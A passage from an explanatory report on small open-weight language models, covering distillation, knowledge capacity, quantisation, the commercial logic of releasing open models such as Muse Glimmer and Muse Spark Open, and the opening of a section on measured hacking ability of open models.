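and training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Consider again the student that gives "gravel" 38%. Whenever it writes "gravel", the score is log(0.02/0.38), or −2.9, and training makes the word less likely in that position. If it writes "tea", the score is zero, because the two models agree. The same happens in the middle of a long task. The teacher's probabilities take account of the wrong file that the student has just opened, so a student that carries on regardless gets low scores, provided the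 teacher would have gone back.

Averaged over the student's own text, the score is minus the reverse KL divergence, which is the KL divergence with the student's and teacher's distributions swapped. Pre-training distillation penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while on-policy distillation penalises it for writing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The student in the example writes "coffee" only 2% of the time, so it would rarely get the positive score of 2.9 that would train it to write the word more often. On-policy distillation should therefore work best on a student that already resembles its teacher, which may be why Meta left it until last.

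Meta also used reinforcement learning in the same phase, for general, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. This method rewards the student for its results rather than for matching the teacher. In a coding task, for example, the student might receive a reward when its finished program passes the tests. It can in principle find solutions that the teacher would not have found, but a single reward for an attempt of thousands of tokens gives little information about which tokens mattered. On-policy distillation scores every token, but only on how well it matches the teacher, so the two methods complement each other.

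Muse Glimmer's refusals also come from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Meta says it trained the model on curated examples of safe behaviour, then penalised policy violations and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests.

### How good the teacher should be

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested whether a developer should always use its best model as the teacher. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model by its cross-entropy, the next-token loss on text held back from training. A cross-entropy of 2.3 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 10%.

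For a model trained in the ordinary way, they fitted the formula

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Adding data shrinks the term B/D^β but leaves A/N^α alone, so a small model eventually stops benefiting from more text.

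For a distilled student, they fitted

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

where N and D now belong to the student and the constants have new values. The second part measures how imperfectly the student imitates its teacher, and it shrinks as the student grows or sees more data. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss that the student would have reached by ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data do not appear separately. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly are equally useful if they have the same loss. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

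A better teacher lowers the first part of the formula but raises g, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Beyond some point, g rises by more than the first part falls, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues also prove that it can occur in a much simpler setting.

Suppose the right answer has three components of sizes 3, 4 and 12, and a teacher's answer can have a total length (the square root of the sum of squares) of at most 5. A teacher that can represent only the first two components gets them exactly right, since √(3² + 4²) is 5, but misses the third, for an error of 12. A more capable teacher can represent all three but must shrink them to stay within the limit. It answers 1.2, 1.5 and 4.6, which cuts its error to 8. The student can represent only the first two components. It learns 3 and 4 from the weaker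 teacher, for an error of 12, and 1.2 and 1.5 from the stronger one, for an error of 12.4. The student does worse with the stronger teacher because shrinking the first two components reduces the error only for a model that can also represent the third.

Language models do not have a length limit of this kind, so the example shows only that the effect is possible. In the experiments with real models, the gap depended on how much the teacher and student differed in learning ability, which depends only partly on size. Other researchers have tried to reduce the gap by stopping the teacher's training early or by distilling through a model of intermediate size. Muse Spark may have been too strong a teacher for Muse Glimmer, but testing that would require training a second student with a weaker teacher.

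Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training for the same student. Ordinary training always caught up when given enough data or computing power, because the student could then learn from text what it would have learned from the teacher. Distillation was more efficient only if the data or computing power stayed below a limit that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. For a developer that wants a single small model and has no teacher, training the model directly is more efficient.

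A company with a flagship already has a teacher and has paid for it by selling access, but it still has to run the teacher over the training text. By the usual approximation, running a model takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes 6. A teacher that activates as many parameters as the student therefore adds about a third to the compute needed for training, and one that activates three times as many doubles it. The extra compute may be worthwhile, but the study by Busbridge and colleagues isn't enough to establish that for a model of Muse Glimmer's size. Developers often train small models on many trillions of tokens, far more than the study used, and ordinary training catches up with distillation as the token count rises. The study also tested only logit distillation during pre-training, on English web text that is poorly suited to developing reasoning ability,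 so it provides little evidence about the later phases of Meta's recipe.

### Why small models lose facts first

A model can reuse a method of reasoning. The steps of long division are the same for every pair of numbers, so a model that has learned them does not need to store each answer. Most facts, such as the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century chemist, cannot be derived from anything else the model has learned, so it must either store each one separately or lack it.

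In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li tried to measure how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models on artificial facts in a fixed form, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), so they knew exactly how much information the data contained. The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The limit stayed the same when they compressed the weights to 8 bits each. Later work reviewed in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the figure at 3.6 bits for GPT-type models, so 2 to 4 bits is a reasonable range.

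At 2 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model can hold 60 billion bits (7.5 gigabytes) of facts, and a 1-trillion-parameter model can hold 2 trillion bits (250 gigabytes). If the true figure is 4 bits, both capacities double, and the larger model can still hold 33 times as much.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could store up to 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, if it saw clean facts many times during training. Real training data contains a great deal besides encyclopedia facts, and mentions many of those facts only once or twice. Another estimate, in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, is that memorising every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates measure different collections under different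 conditions, but in both of them capacity grows in proportion to model size. A small model tends to keep the facts that appear often in its training data and lose the rare ones.

Distillation does not increase the amount of information a smaller model can store. Muse Spark may assign a 95% probability to a chemist's correct birthplace, but Muse Glimmer can't reproduce this for every chemist if it lacks the capacity to store the answers. It can still learn that such questions usually get a confident reply. Busbridge and colleagues cite earlier research in which student models were more confident than their teachers. This confidence might contribute to Muse Glimmer's high hallucination rate, but Meta has not published a test of the cause.

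Test scores suggest that a model can use search tools to find many facts it does not store. Meta reports that Muse Glimmer scores 75% on DeepSearch QA, a test of research with search, while its results on AA-Omniscience imply that it answers only about 27% of factual questions correctly from memory. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the scores does not measure how much search helps.

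However, search cannot find information that nobody has put online, and a model running without an internet connection can consult only the documents on the machine. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Given an unusual set of symptoms, a large model may suggest a rare disease whose name it has stored, while a small model that has not stored the name must search for the symptoms and may not recognise the right page among a hundred similar ones.

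Longer reasoning can make up for some of a model's lack of size, but only on problems where the model can work out the answer. It can calculate the weekday of 3 March 1911 from the rules of the calendar, or reject a date of birth that falls after the person's death, but it cannot deduce the chemist's birthplace. Muse Glimmer offers four levels of reasoning, from "low" to "xhigh".

Long chains of reasoning take time to generate. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, Meta measured about 75 tokens a second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take more than two minutes. Meta also supplies a drafter, a small network that proposes blocks of 16 tokens for the main model to check at once. The drafter raises the speed to 233 tokens a second, which shortens the same reasoning to 43 seconds. The output is the same because the main model replaces any token it would not have produced.

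### Pruning and quantisation

A developer can also shrink a trained model by pruning it, which means removing parts such as whole layers or some of the units within each layer. The developer usually estimates how much each part contributes to the output, deletes the parts that contribute least, and then trains the remainder again. Distillation suits this last step because the original model can act as the teacher. NVIDIA used pruning and distillation together to make its Minitron models. According to Busbridge and colleagues, Minitron is one of the model families for which distillation produced better results than ordinary pre-training.

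Pruning Muse Glimmer could save the most in its feed-forward blocks, which together hold about 20.7 billion parameters, roughly three-quarters of the text decoder. Each of the model's 52 layers contains one block, made of three tables of 6,656 by 19,968 weights. Narrowing every block by a quarter would remove about 5 billion parameters. Deleting weights can also remove facts the model had stored, and retraining can recover only what fits in the weights that remain. Meta's announcement does not mention pruning and describes Muse Glimmer as having a compact architecture of its own.

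Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. To make the best use of those 16, the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. If a block contains the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.07 and 0.28, and its scale is 0.04, the software can store them as the whole numbers 3, −8, 2 and 7. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.12, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.28, close to the original weights.

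A single large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If the block also contained −3.2, the scale would have to rise to 0.4, and both 0.12 and 0.07 would round to zero. The common formats therefore use small blocks and keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

Muse Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, which take 59.2 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Artificial Analysis rounds this to 60 GB. At exactly 4 bits each, they would take 14.8 GB, but the actual files are larger because they also contain scales and keep some parts at higher precision. Meta offers the text decoder in versions of 16.8 GB and 19.7 GB, or about 4.8 and 5.6 bits per weight. Adding the 1.4 GB image encoder to the smaller version gives about 18 GB. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, ran a build of that size on his own computer and likes it because it leaves plenty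 of memory for other programs on a 32 GB machine.

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. It stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache, which Raschka puts at 52 KiB per token for Muse Glimmer and 840 KiB for Gemma 4 31B. At 52 KiB per token, Muse Glimmer's full context of 131,072 tokens would take about 7 GB. But three out of every four layers use only the last 2,048 tokens and can discard the rest, which reduces the minimum to about 1.8 GB. Everything, including the drafter, then fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

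Meta measured the loss of quality as an average over 15 benchmarks. The 19.7 GB version lost 0.2% and the 16.8 GB version 1.0%. These losses are small for a memory reduction of two-thirds or more, but they are the developer's own figures, and an average can hide a larger loss on one kind of task, plausibly recalling rare facts. If a model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a 4-bit weight has much less spare capacity than a 16-bit one. Allen-Zhu and Li found that compression to 8 bits leaves capacity unchanged, but this does not establish whether the same is true of Meta's more heavily compressed files.

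### The densing law

As training methods improve, a given ability needs fewer parameters each year. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to measure how fast this happens. The group defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters that a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The group fitted a trend to 29 open base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026).

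If that rate continued, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 12 in a year. A model with 80 billion parameters would match a 1-trillion-parameter model after twelve months, and one with 30 billion would match it after about seventeen.

In 2026, Muse Glimmer came within a point of Kimi K2.5 on the Artificial Analysis index with 33 times fewer parameters, about half a year after Kimi K2.5 came out. This isn't directly comparable with the law's rate, though it looks faster. The law concerns the densest model available at each date, and Kimi K2.5 was probably not the smallest model that could have reached its score. Kimi K2.5 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so its total parameter count overstates the computation behind each token. Alibaba's models make a cleaner comparison because their size stayed the same. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 14 points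 higher than Qwen3.6 27B, apparently on the same version of the index.

These scores support the trend the law describes but can't confirm a doubling time of 3.3 months. They come from finished models that reason at length before answering, whereas the law describes base models. Density also depends on which benchmarks are used to calculate it. The Tsinghua group acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability. It relied on widely used tests, which developers can train their models to do well on.

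Factual knowledge does not seem to follow the trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared about 100 open-weight models and found that newer ones reason better for their size but store no more facts per parameter than older ones. Artificial Analysis' results for Muse Glimmer are consistent with this, since it is about as factually accurate as other models its size. If both patterns continue, a later 30-billion-parameter model could reason as well as Muse Spark does now but would still need to look up most of the rare facts that Muse Spark has stored.

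## What decides how much capability to release

A developer can make its open model more capable by training it longer or giving it more parameters, so the gap between that model and its flagship is partly a choice. To be worth releasing commercially, the open model should be at least as good as the best rival that runs on the same hardware. But if it is too good, customers may stop paying for the flagship. Memory and running cost limit which sizes are useful. A dangerous ability can also be a reason not to release a model, even when the release would be profitable.

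### The best rival on the same hardware

Open-weight models are free to download, so a company can't make up for a weak one by cutting its price. A user who can run either of two models has little reason to choose the worse one, so a new model is worth releasing only if it at least matches the best rival.

A model's main competitors depend on how much memory the user has. A compressed 30-billion-parameter model such as Muse Glimmer fits on a 24 GB graphics card. A model twice as large, compressed in the same way, would take about 36 GB. That is too much for a 32 GB gaming card but less than half the memory of an 80 GB data-centre GPU, whose owner could run a better model. Developers therefore have a reason to choose sizes that nearly fill a common amount of memory, as gpt-oss-120b does on an 80 GB GPU.

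Speed matters as well. To produce a token, the machine has to read every active weight from memory, so a dense model twice the size runs at roughly half the speed. On the card where Muse Glimmer generates 75 tokens a second without its drafter, a dense model twice as large would generate fewer than 40, even if it fitted. A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of this slowdown but still has to hold all its weights in memory. At 8 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open would take 816 GB, too much for one 512 GB Mac Studio, which is why Meta suggests two.

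OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores lower than its best-known rival, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but needs less hardware. In the May 2026 edition of the ECI, Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b 140.8 points and Qwen3-235B, which came out 11 days earlier, 145.8. On these scores alone, OpenAI's model appears to be below the floor, though the 90% intervals overlap, at 135.3–148.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 142.3–153.0 for Qwen3-235B. Alibaba's model has twice as many parameters and needs about 118 GB at 4 bits per weight, so it doesn't fit on the single GPU for which OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b. It also activates 22 billion parameters per token, more than four times as many as OpenAI's model.

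Despite its lower score, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. That count includes repeat and automated downloads, and it doesn't show how many more users the model would have had with a higher score. By April 2026, however, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored more than four points higher with less than a third as many parameters. A developer that wants to keep a competitive open model therefore has to keep releasing new ones.

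Muse Glimmer is a clearer case of a model below the floor. On the Artificial Analysis index, it beat Gemma 4 31B by five points but trailed the slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B by three. A week later, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 17 points higher than Muse Glimmer. Meta, however, reported that Muse Glimmer beat both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B on half of the roughly two dozen benchmarks it ran, including tests of online research and code generation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

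Meta chose those benchmarks, but a model that is worse overall can still be the best choice for a particular job. Muse Glimmer did better than Qwen3.6 27B at using a simulated bank's software, which is relevant to the local agents Meta built it for. Some organisations also refuse to use Chinese models, so their floor is the best model from elsewhere. The floor is therefore lower for some tasks and users than an overall ranking suggests. But after Qwen 3.8 27B came out, Muse Glimmer probably had to rely mainly on users with these needs.

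### Versioning and damaged goods

Sellers had to decide how good to make the cheaper version of a product long before language models existed. In *Information Rules* (1998), the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian describe how sellers of information do this. Writing a program or compiling a database is expensive, but another copy costs almost nothing, so cost is a poor guide to price. Sellers would like to charge each customer what the product is worth to them, but they can't observe this. They can instead offer several versions at different prices and let customers choose, which Shapiro and Varian call versioning. The cheaper version has to be good enough to attract people who wouldn't pay for the expensive one, but bad enough that other customers still buy the expensive one.

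Sometimes a seller makes the cheaper version of a product by degrading the expensive one. Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee called the results "damaged goods" in a 1996 paper of that name. One of their examples is an IBM laser printer that printed 10 pages a minute. IBM also sold a cheaper, nearly identical model that printed only five because it had an added component that slowed it down. The slower printer cost more to make. Deneckere and McAfee showed that this practice can still leave the seller and buyers of both versions better off, since some people who would otherwise have gone without a printer get one.

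Meta sells access to Muse Spark 1.2 in a similar way. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a "contributor" tier that costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. The discounts imply standard prices of $1.25 and $4.25. Customers on the contributor tier let Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers, and can make only 60 requests a minute instead of 3,000. Both tiers use the same model, but a business with confidential data or heavy traffic will pay the full price.

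A smaller open model differs from IBM's slow printer in several ways. It is cheaper to run than the flagship, which gives some customers a reason besides price to prefer it. It also earns its developer nothing directly, and the developer cannot withdraw it if too many customers switch. Customers can also recover some of the missing capability by fine-tuning the model. A company that fine-tunes it on its own insurance claims may get better results on claims than it would from the flagship, even if the flagship is far ahead on general benchmarks. A developer that judges the gap only by benchmark scores at release may therefore underestimate how many customers it will lose.

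### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells a flagship that scores 60 on some index and is deciding whether to release an open model that scores 35, 40, 45 or 50. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer earns the following yearly margins, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving the customers, from customers with different needs:

| Lowest score that satisfies the customer | Yearly flagship margin |
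|---|---|
| 35 | $10 million |
| 40 | $20 million |
| 45 | $40 million |
| 50 | $80 million |
| 55 | $160 million |

We assume for now that customers leave the flagship as soon as an open model satisfies them. If there are no rival open models, a developer that releases one scoring 45 loses the first three groups, which are worth $70 million a year. If a rival has already released a model that scores 40, the first two groups, worth $30 million, have already left, so the same release costs the developer only the remaining $40 million.

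The release also brings adoption. Outside programmers build tools for the model, find its faults and learn to work with the developer's products. Suppose this is worth $20 million a year for an open model that scores 35, $35 million for one that scores 40, $50 million for 45 and $60 million for 50, but nothing if a rival's open model is as good or better. When the new model beats the rival,

net gain = value of adoption − (M(new model) − M(rival))

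where M(x) is the total margin from all customers whom a score of x satisfies. With a rival at 40, for instance, releasing a model that scores 45 gains 50 − (70 − 30), or $10 million. The table gives the result for each combination in millions of dollars.

| Best rival open model | Release at 35 | Release at 40 | Release at 45 | Release at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | +5 | −20 | −90 |
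| 35 | 0 | +15 | −10 | −80 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | +10 | −60 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

Without a rival, the developer does best by releasing a model that scores 35. Its best choice rises to 40 when a rival's model scores 35, and to 45 when the rival's reaches 40. Releasing a model that scores 45 would lose $20 million without a rival but gains $10 million once the rival reaches 40, because the rival has already taken $30 million of the $70 million in margin that the release would have cost.

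However, strong rivals do not always make a release worthwhile. When the rival reaches 45, the developer has to release at 50 to attract anyone. It would then lose customers worth $80 million to gain adoption worth $60 million, so it does better to release nothing.

The value of adoption is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and much of it comes later. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to fit a model in which developers choose how open to be and application builders then choose which AI model to use. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so longer-term aims must explain why developers release as much as they do. Because they inferred these benefits from developers' choices, the result depends on how well their model describes those choices.

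### How many customers switch

The example assumes that everyone who could use an open model does so. The best evidence against this comes from Nagle and Yue (2025). *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* combines benchmark scores with daily token counts and prices from OpenRouter for May to September 2025. OpenRouter passes requests to many models through a single interface, so customers can switch models easily.

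Open models cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Yet they handled only about 21% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, users spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open ones.

To check whether price and performance could explain this, Nagle and Yue ran regressions on the models' use in July. Open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed ones with the same price and benchmark scores. The result was not statistically significant in the versions that let the effect of openness vary with benchmark scores. The method also cannot separate openness from other differences, such as reputation. But the same pattern appears in individual cases. For example, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's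 Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on both science and coding questions and was less than a tenth of the price.

They then simulated customers switching to open models. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they moved all its traffic to an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark, if one existed. Spending fell by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose among the open models. Applying the middle figure to an estimated market of $35.1 billion gives savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

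That total is only a rough guide because OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market. The simulation also assumes that the open model would need the same number of tokens for the same work, but a model that reasons longer can lose much of its price advantage. Some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model instead.

For a developer worried about its flagship, a more useful estimate is how much revenue closed models lose to open ones. Nagle and Yue estimated what users of open models on OpenRouter would spend if they had to buy the cheapest closed equivalent instead. Their spending would rise by 1% to 3.5% of the platform's total revenue. Their spending on open models already made up 4% of that revenue, so closed models had lost at most about 8% of it to open ones.

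In the worked example with a rival at 45, if only a quarter of satisfied customers leave, releasing a model that scores 50 costs $20 million instead of $80 million, and the developer gains $40 million overall. But this estimate leaves out some customers who stayed with the flagship because they distrusted the rival. A bank that won't use Alibaba's Qwen may be happy to use an open model from OpenAI, so OpenAI can lose customers to its own release that it would not have lost to Qwen.

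Open models' share of use has grown since 2025. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* describes it as stable at about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens, but in June 2026 the investor Tunguz put it at 69.1% of the tokens that could be attributed to a named open or closed model. Part of the increase may be temporary, because his figure is a snapshot and he notes that use of open models jumps after launches as developers try them.

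Open models' share of revenue is also much smaller than their share of tokens. If they still cost 16% as much as closed models, their 69.1% of tokens would bring in about 26% of the money. The same calculation with the 2025 share gives 4%, which matches what Nagle and Yue found. Closed models would take about three-quarters of spending even on a platform that makes switching easy.

Sales outside OpenRouter also suggest that open models have not eliminated demand for flagships. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's paid interface for developers had handled at the end of March. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose past $65 billion. Some of the growth in open-model use probably comes from work that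 customers would never have paid flagship prices for, such as sorting millions of documents.

### Why a lead of a few months is worth paying for

A model that scores 90% as high as another can make many more mistakes. If a closed model answers 85% of questions correctly, an open model with 90% of its score gets about 76% right. It makes about 24 mistakes per hundred questions instead of 15, or roughly 60% more.

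Whether this matters depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programming task costs $3 on the closed model, which fails 15% of the time, and $0.50 on the open one, which fails 24% of the time. The open model saves $2.50 per task but fails on nine more tasks in every hundred. If someone has to repair each failure, the saving disappears once a repair costs more than about $28, which is less than half an hour of many programmers' time. For a task such as tagging photographs, where a failure costs a few cents, the open model is clearly the better choice.

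Proprietary developers also keep renewing their lead. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of agents. But OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era. By the time an open model matches a flagship, about five months later, the flagship's customers have usually moved to a newer one.

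Benchmarks can also fail to measure what customers are paying for. Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in their own tests, but that staff at their research company, SemiAnalysis, still prefer Fable for everyday work. They attribute this partly to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and partly to benchmarks being a weak measure of real work.

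Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons but could not measure them. A company may have spent months adapting its prompts and software to one model. It may want an established supplier to hold responsible if something goes wrong, or it may not have noticed that a better model exists. Others misunderstand the technology. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign operatives might intercept their queries to a foreign-trained model even if the organisations ran it on their own machines.

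A developer can't rely equally on all of these reasons. Better information would correct the mistaken beliefs, and services like OpenRouter make it easier to switch. Fewer failures should stay valuable for longer, but only if the developer keeps its flagship ahead on the work its customers do.

### What developers gain from releasing models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained his reasons in an essay published with Muse Glimmer in August 2026. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan reports that he opposed banning foreign models but wanted the United States to remove restrictions that he said held American developers back. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* quotes him as calling "balance of power" the foundation of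 safety.

Meta also has commercial reasons to release its models. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it can give away what OpenAI and Anthropic need to sell. Constellation Research argues that this lets Meta put pressure on both companies. Zuckerberg has criticised rivals' "very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Constellation Research adds that Meta could use some good news about its AI, and Nolan suggests that the company may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

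Zuckerberg's essay also defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." This principle benefits a company trying to catch up more than the companies it would learn from. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasts his position with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. This doesn't show that Zuckerberg is insincere about spreading power more widely, but his argument would be more convincing if it required Meta to give something up.

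*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that Meta counted nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models in 2024. Their wide adoption gave Meta influence over how other companies built AI products, but rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

OpenAI says gpt-oss helps organisations that lack the budget or flexibility to use proprietary models. If these organisations would not have bought GPT-5, OpenAI loses little by giving them a weaker model, and some may become customers later. Google says it released Gemma to help developers and researchers build AI responsibly. Its announcement also offered new Google Cloud customers $300 in credits, so it hoped to earn money by renting out the computers that run the model. Alibaba also has a large cloud business and can earn money from Qwen in the same way.

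*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) discusses a more critical interpretation, in which "open washing" strengthens the leading companies. It also considers how companies that build on these models gain opportunities but become dependent on the firms that supply them. Open weights limit that dependence because a customer can keep using a model after its developer stops supporting it. But few customers can train the next version, so they still have to wait for whatever the developer decides to release.

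Lost sales are not the only consideration in how much capability companies release. Google relies less than OpenAI on selling model access because it has advertising and cloud businesses, yet Gemma 4 31B trailed Google's flagship by 12 ECI points at release, while gpt-oss-120b trailed OpenAI's by nine. Google's choice to keep Gemma small enough for personal computers probably explains part of the difference.

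### What happened to Muse Spark 1.2

Meta has come closest to releasing the weights of its flagship. It kept the weights of the first Muse Spark private at launch in April 2026, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported at the time that Meta planned to release a version under an open-source licence. According to Ars Technica, Meta promised in August to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, within "the next few weeks".

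Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, just over nine weeks after that promise. Arab48, citing SiliconANGLE, reports that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2 and has had additional safety training for use outside Meta's own services. Meta therefore essentially kept its promise, though the published weights differ from those behind the hosted model.

By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model, because Meta had recently launched the stronger Muse Wonder, whose weights it keeps private. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

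The timing makes commercial sense because customers with the most demanding work could now pay for Muse Wonder, so opening the older model put less revenue at risk. Many other customers already had a good open alternative in Kimi K3, and those willing to leave Meta for an open programming model could have done so when it came out in July. In Meta's own results, reported by Arab48, Kimi K3 scored 85 on a programming test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, although Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using tools. Meta could still offer something new to buyers who wanted an American model, and it describes Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

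Meta also used the licence to protect its sales. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains that a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model. Without such a condition, hosts can compete on price. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 but only OpenAI and Microsoft offering GPT-5. The condition lets Meta decide which large cloud companies may undercut its own service, while customers can still run the model themselves. Muse Glimmer, which threatens Meta's sales much less, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

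Meta's decision suggests that a developer can keep its flagship closed while it leads and release its weights when a successor arrives. Customers who can wait may get nearly the same model a few months later without paying for access, so the developer has to keep producing successors worth paying for. Meta can do this more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI because it can fund new models from advertising, while they depend much more on selling access to their current ones.

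## Dangerous capabilities in downloadable models

Making an open model better at programming usually makes it better at breaking into computers as well. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes into working attacks on the Firefox browser. The evidence on biology is thinner and harder to interpret. Almost all of these results come from models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the danger of a model that fits on a laptop is largely unmeasured.

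### Why programming skill brings hacking skill

An attack on software usually starts from a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers didn't intend. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of the mistake. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read unfamiliar code and work out how it will behave on unusual input. To build an exploit, it has to write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Programmers do much the same when they fix bugs, so it is hard to train a model for one job without improving it at the other.

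Training for long tasks has a similar effect. An attack on a company's network may take 30 steps or more, each depending on the ones before it. A model that completes each step 90% of the time, and can't recover from a failure, would get through 32 steps about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would succeed about 52% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these figures exaggerate the difference. But the reliability that lets a model finish a long programming job also helps it finish an attack.

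Test scores fit this explanation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on both ordinary programming and hacking, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that open-weight model with three closed ones. PortBench measures how well a model can rewrite a program in another language. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable software and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker wants.

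| Model | PortBench (programming) | ExploitBench (exploits) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, closed | 80.1% | 57.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.5, closed | 78.0% | 40.7% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, closed | 60.7% | 38.1% | 90.9% |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | 41.7% | 21.4% | 91.4% |

The four models rank in the same order on programming and exploits, though they are almost level on science questions. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but Z.ai's next release fits the pattern. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, using the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more post-training. According to Z.ai's own figures in My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 on a test of command-line work, up from 4.6 for GLM-5.2, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4%. On ExploitGym, a set of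 869 exploit tasks, it solved 105 within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

noze's *GLM-5.3* recounts that Z.ai described the model's hacking skills as "emergent", which suggests they were a by-product of more general training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also trained the model specifically on cyber tasks. The model's hacking ability clearly rose along with its general ability, but nobody outside Z.ai can tell how much of the hacking ability would have appeared without the extra training.

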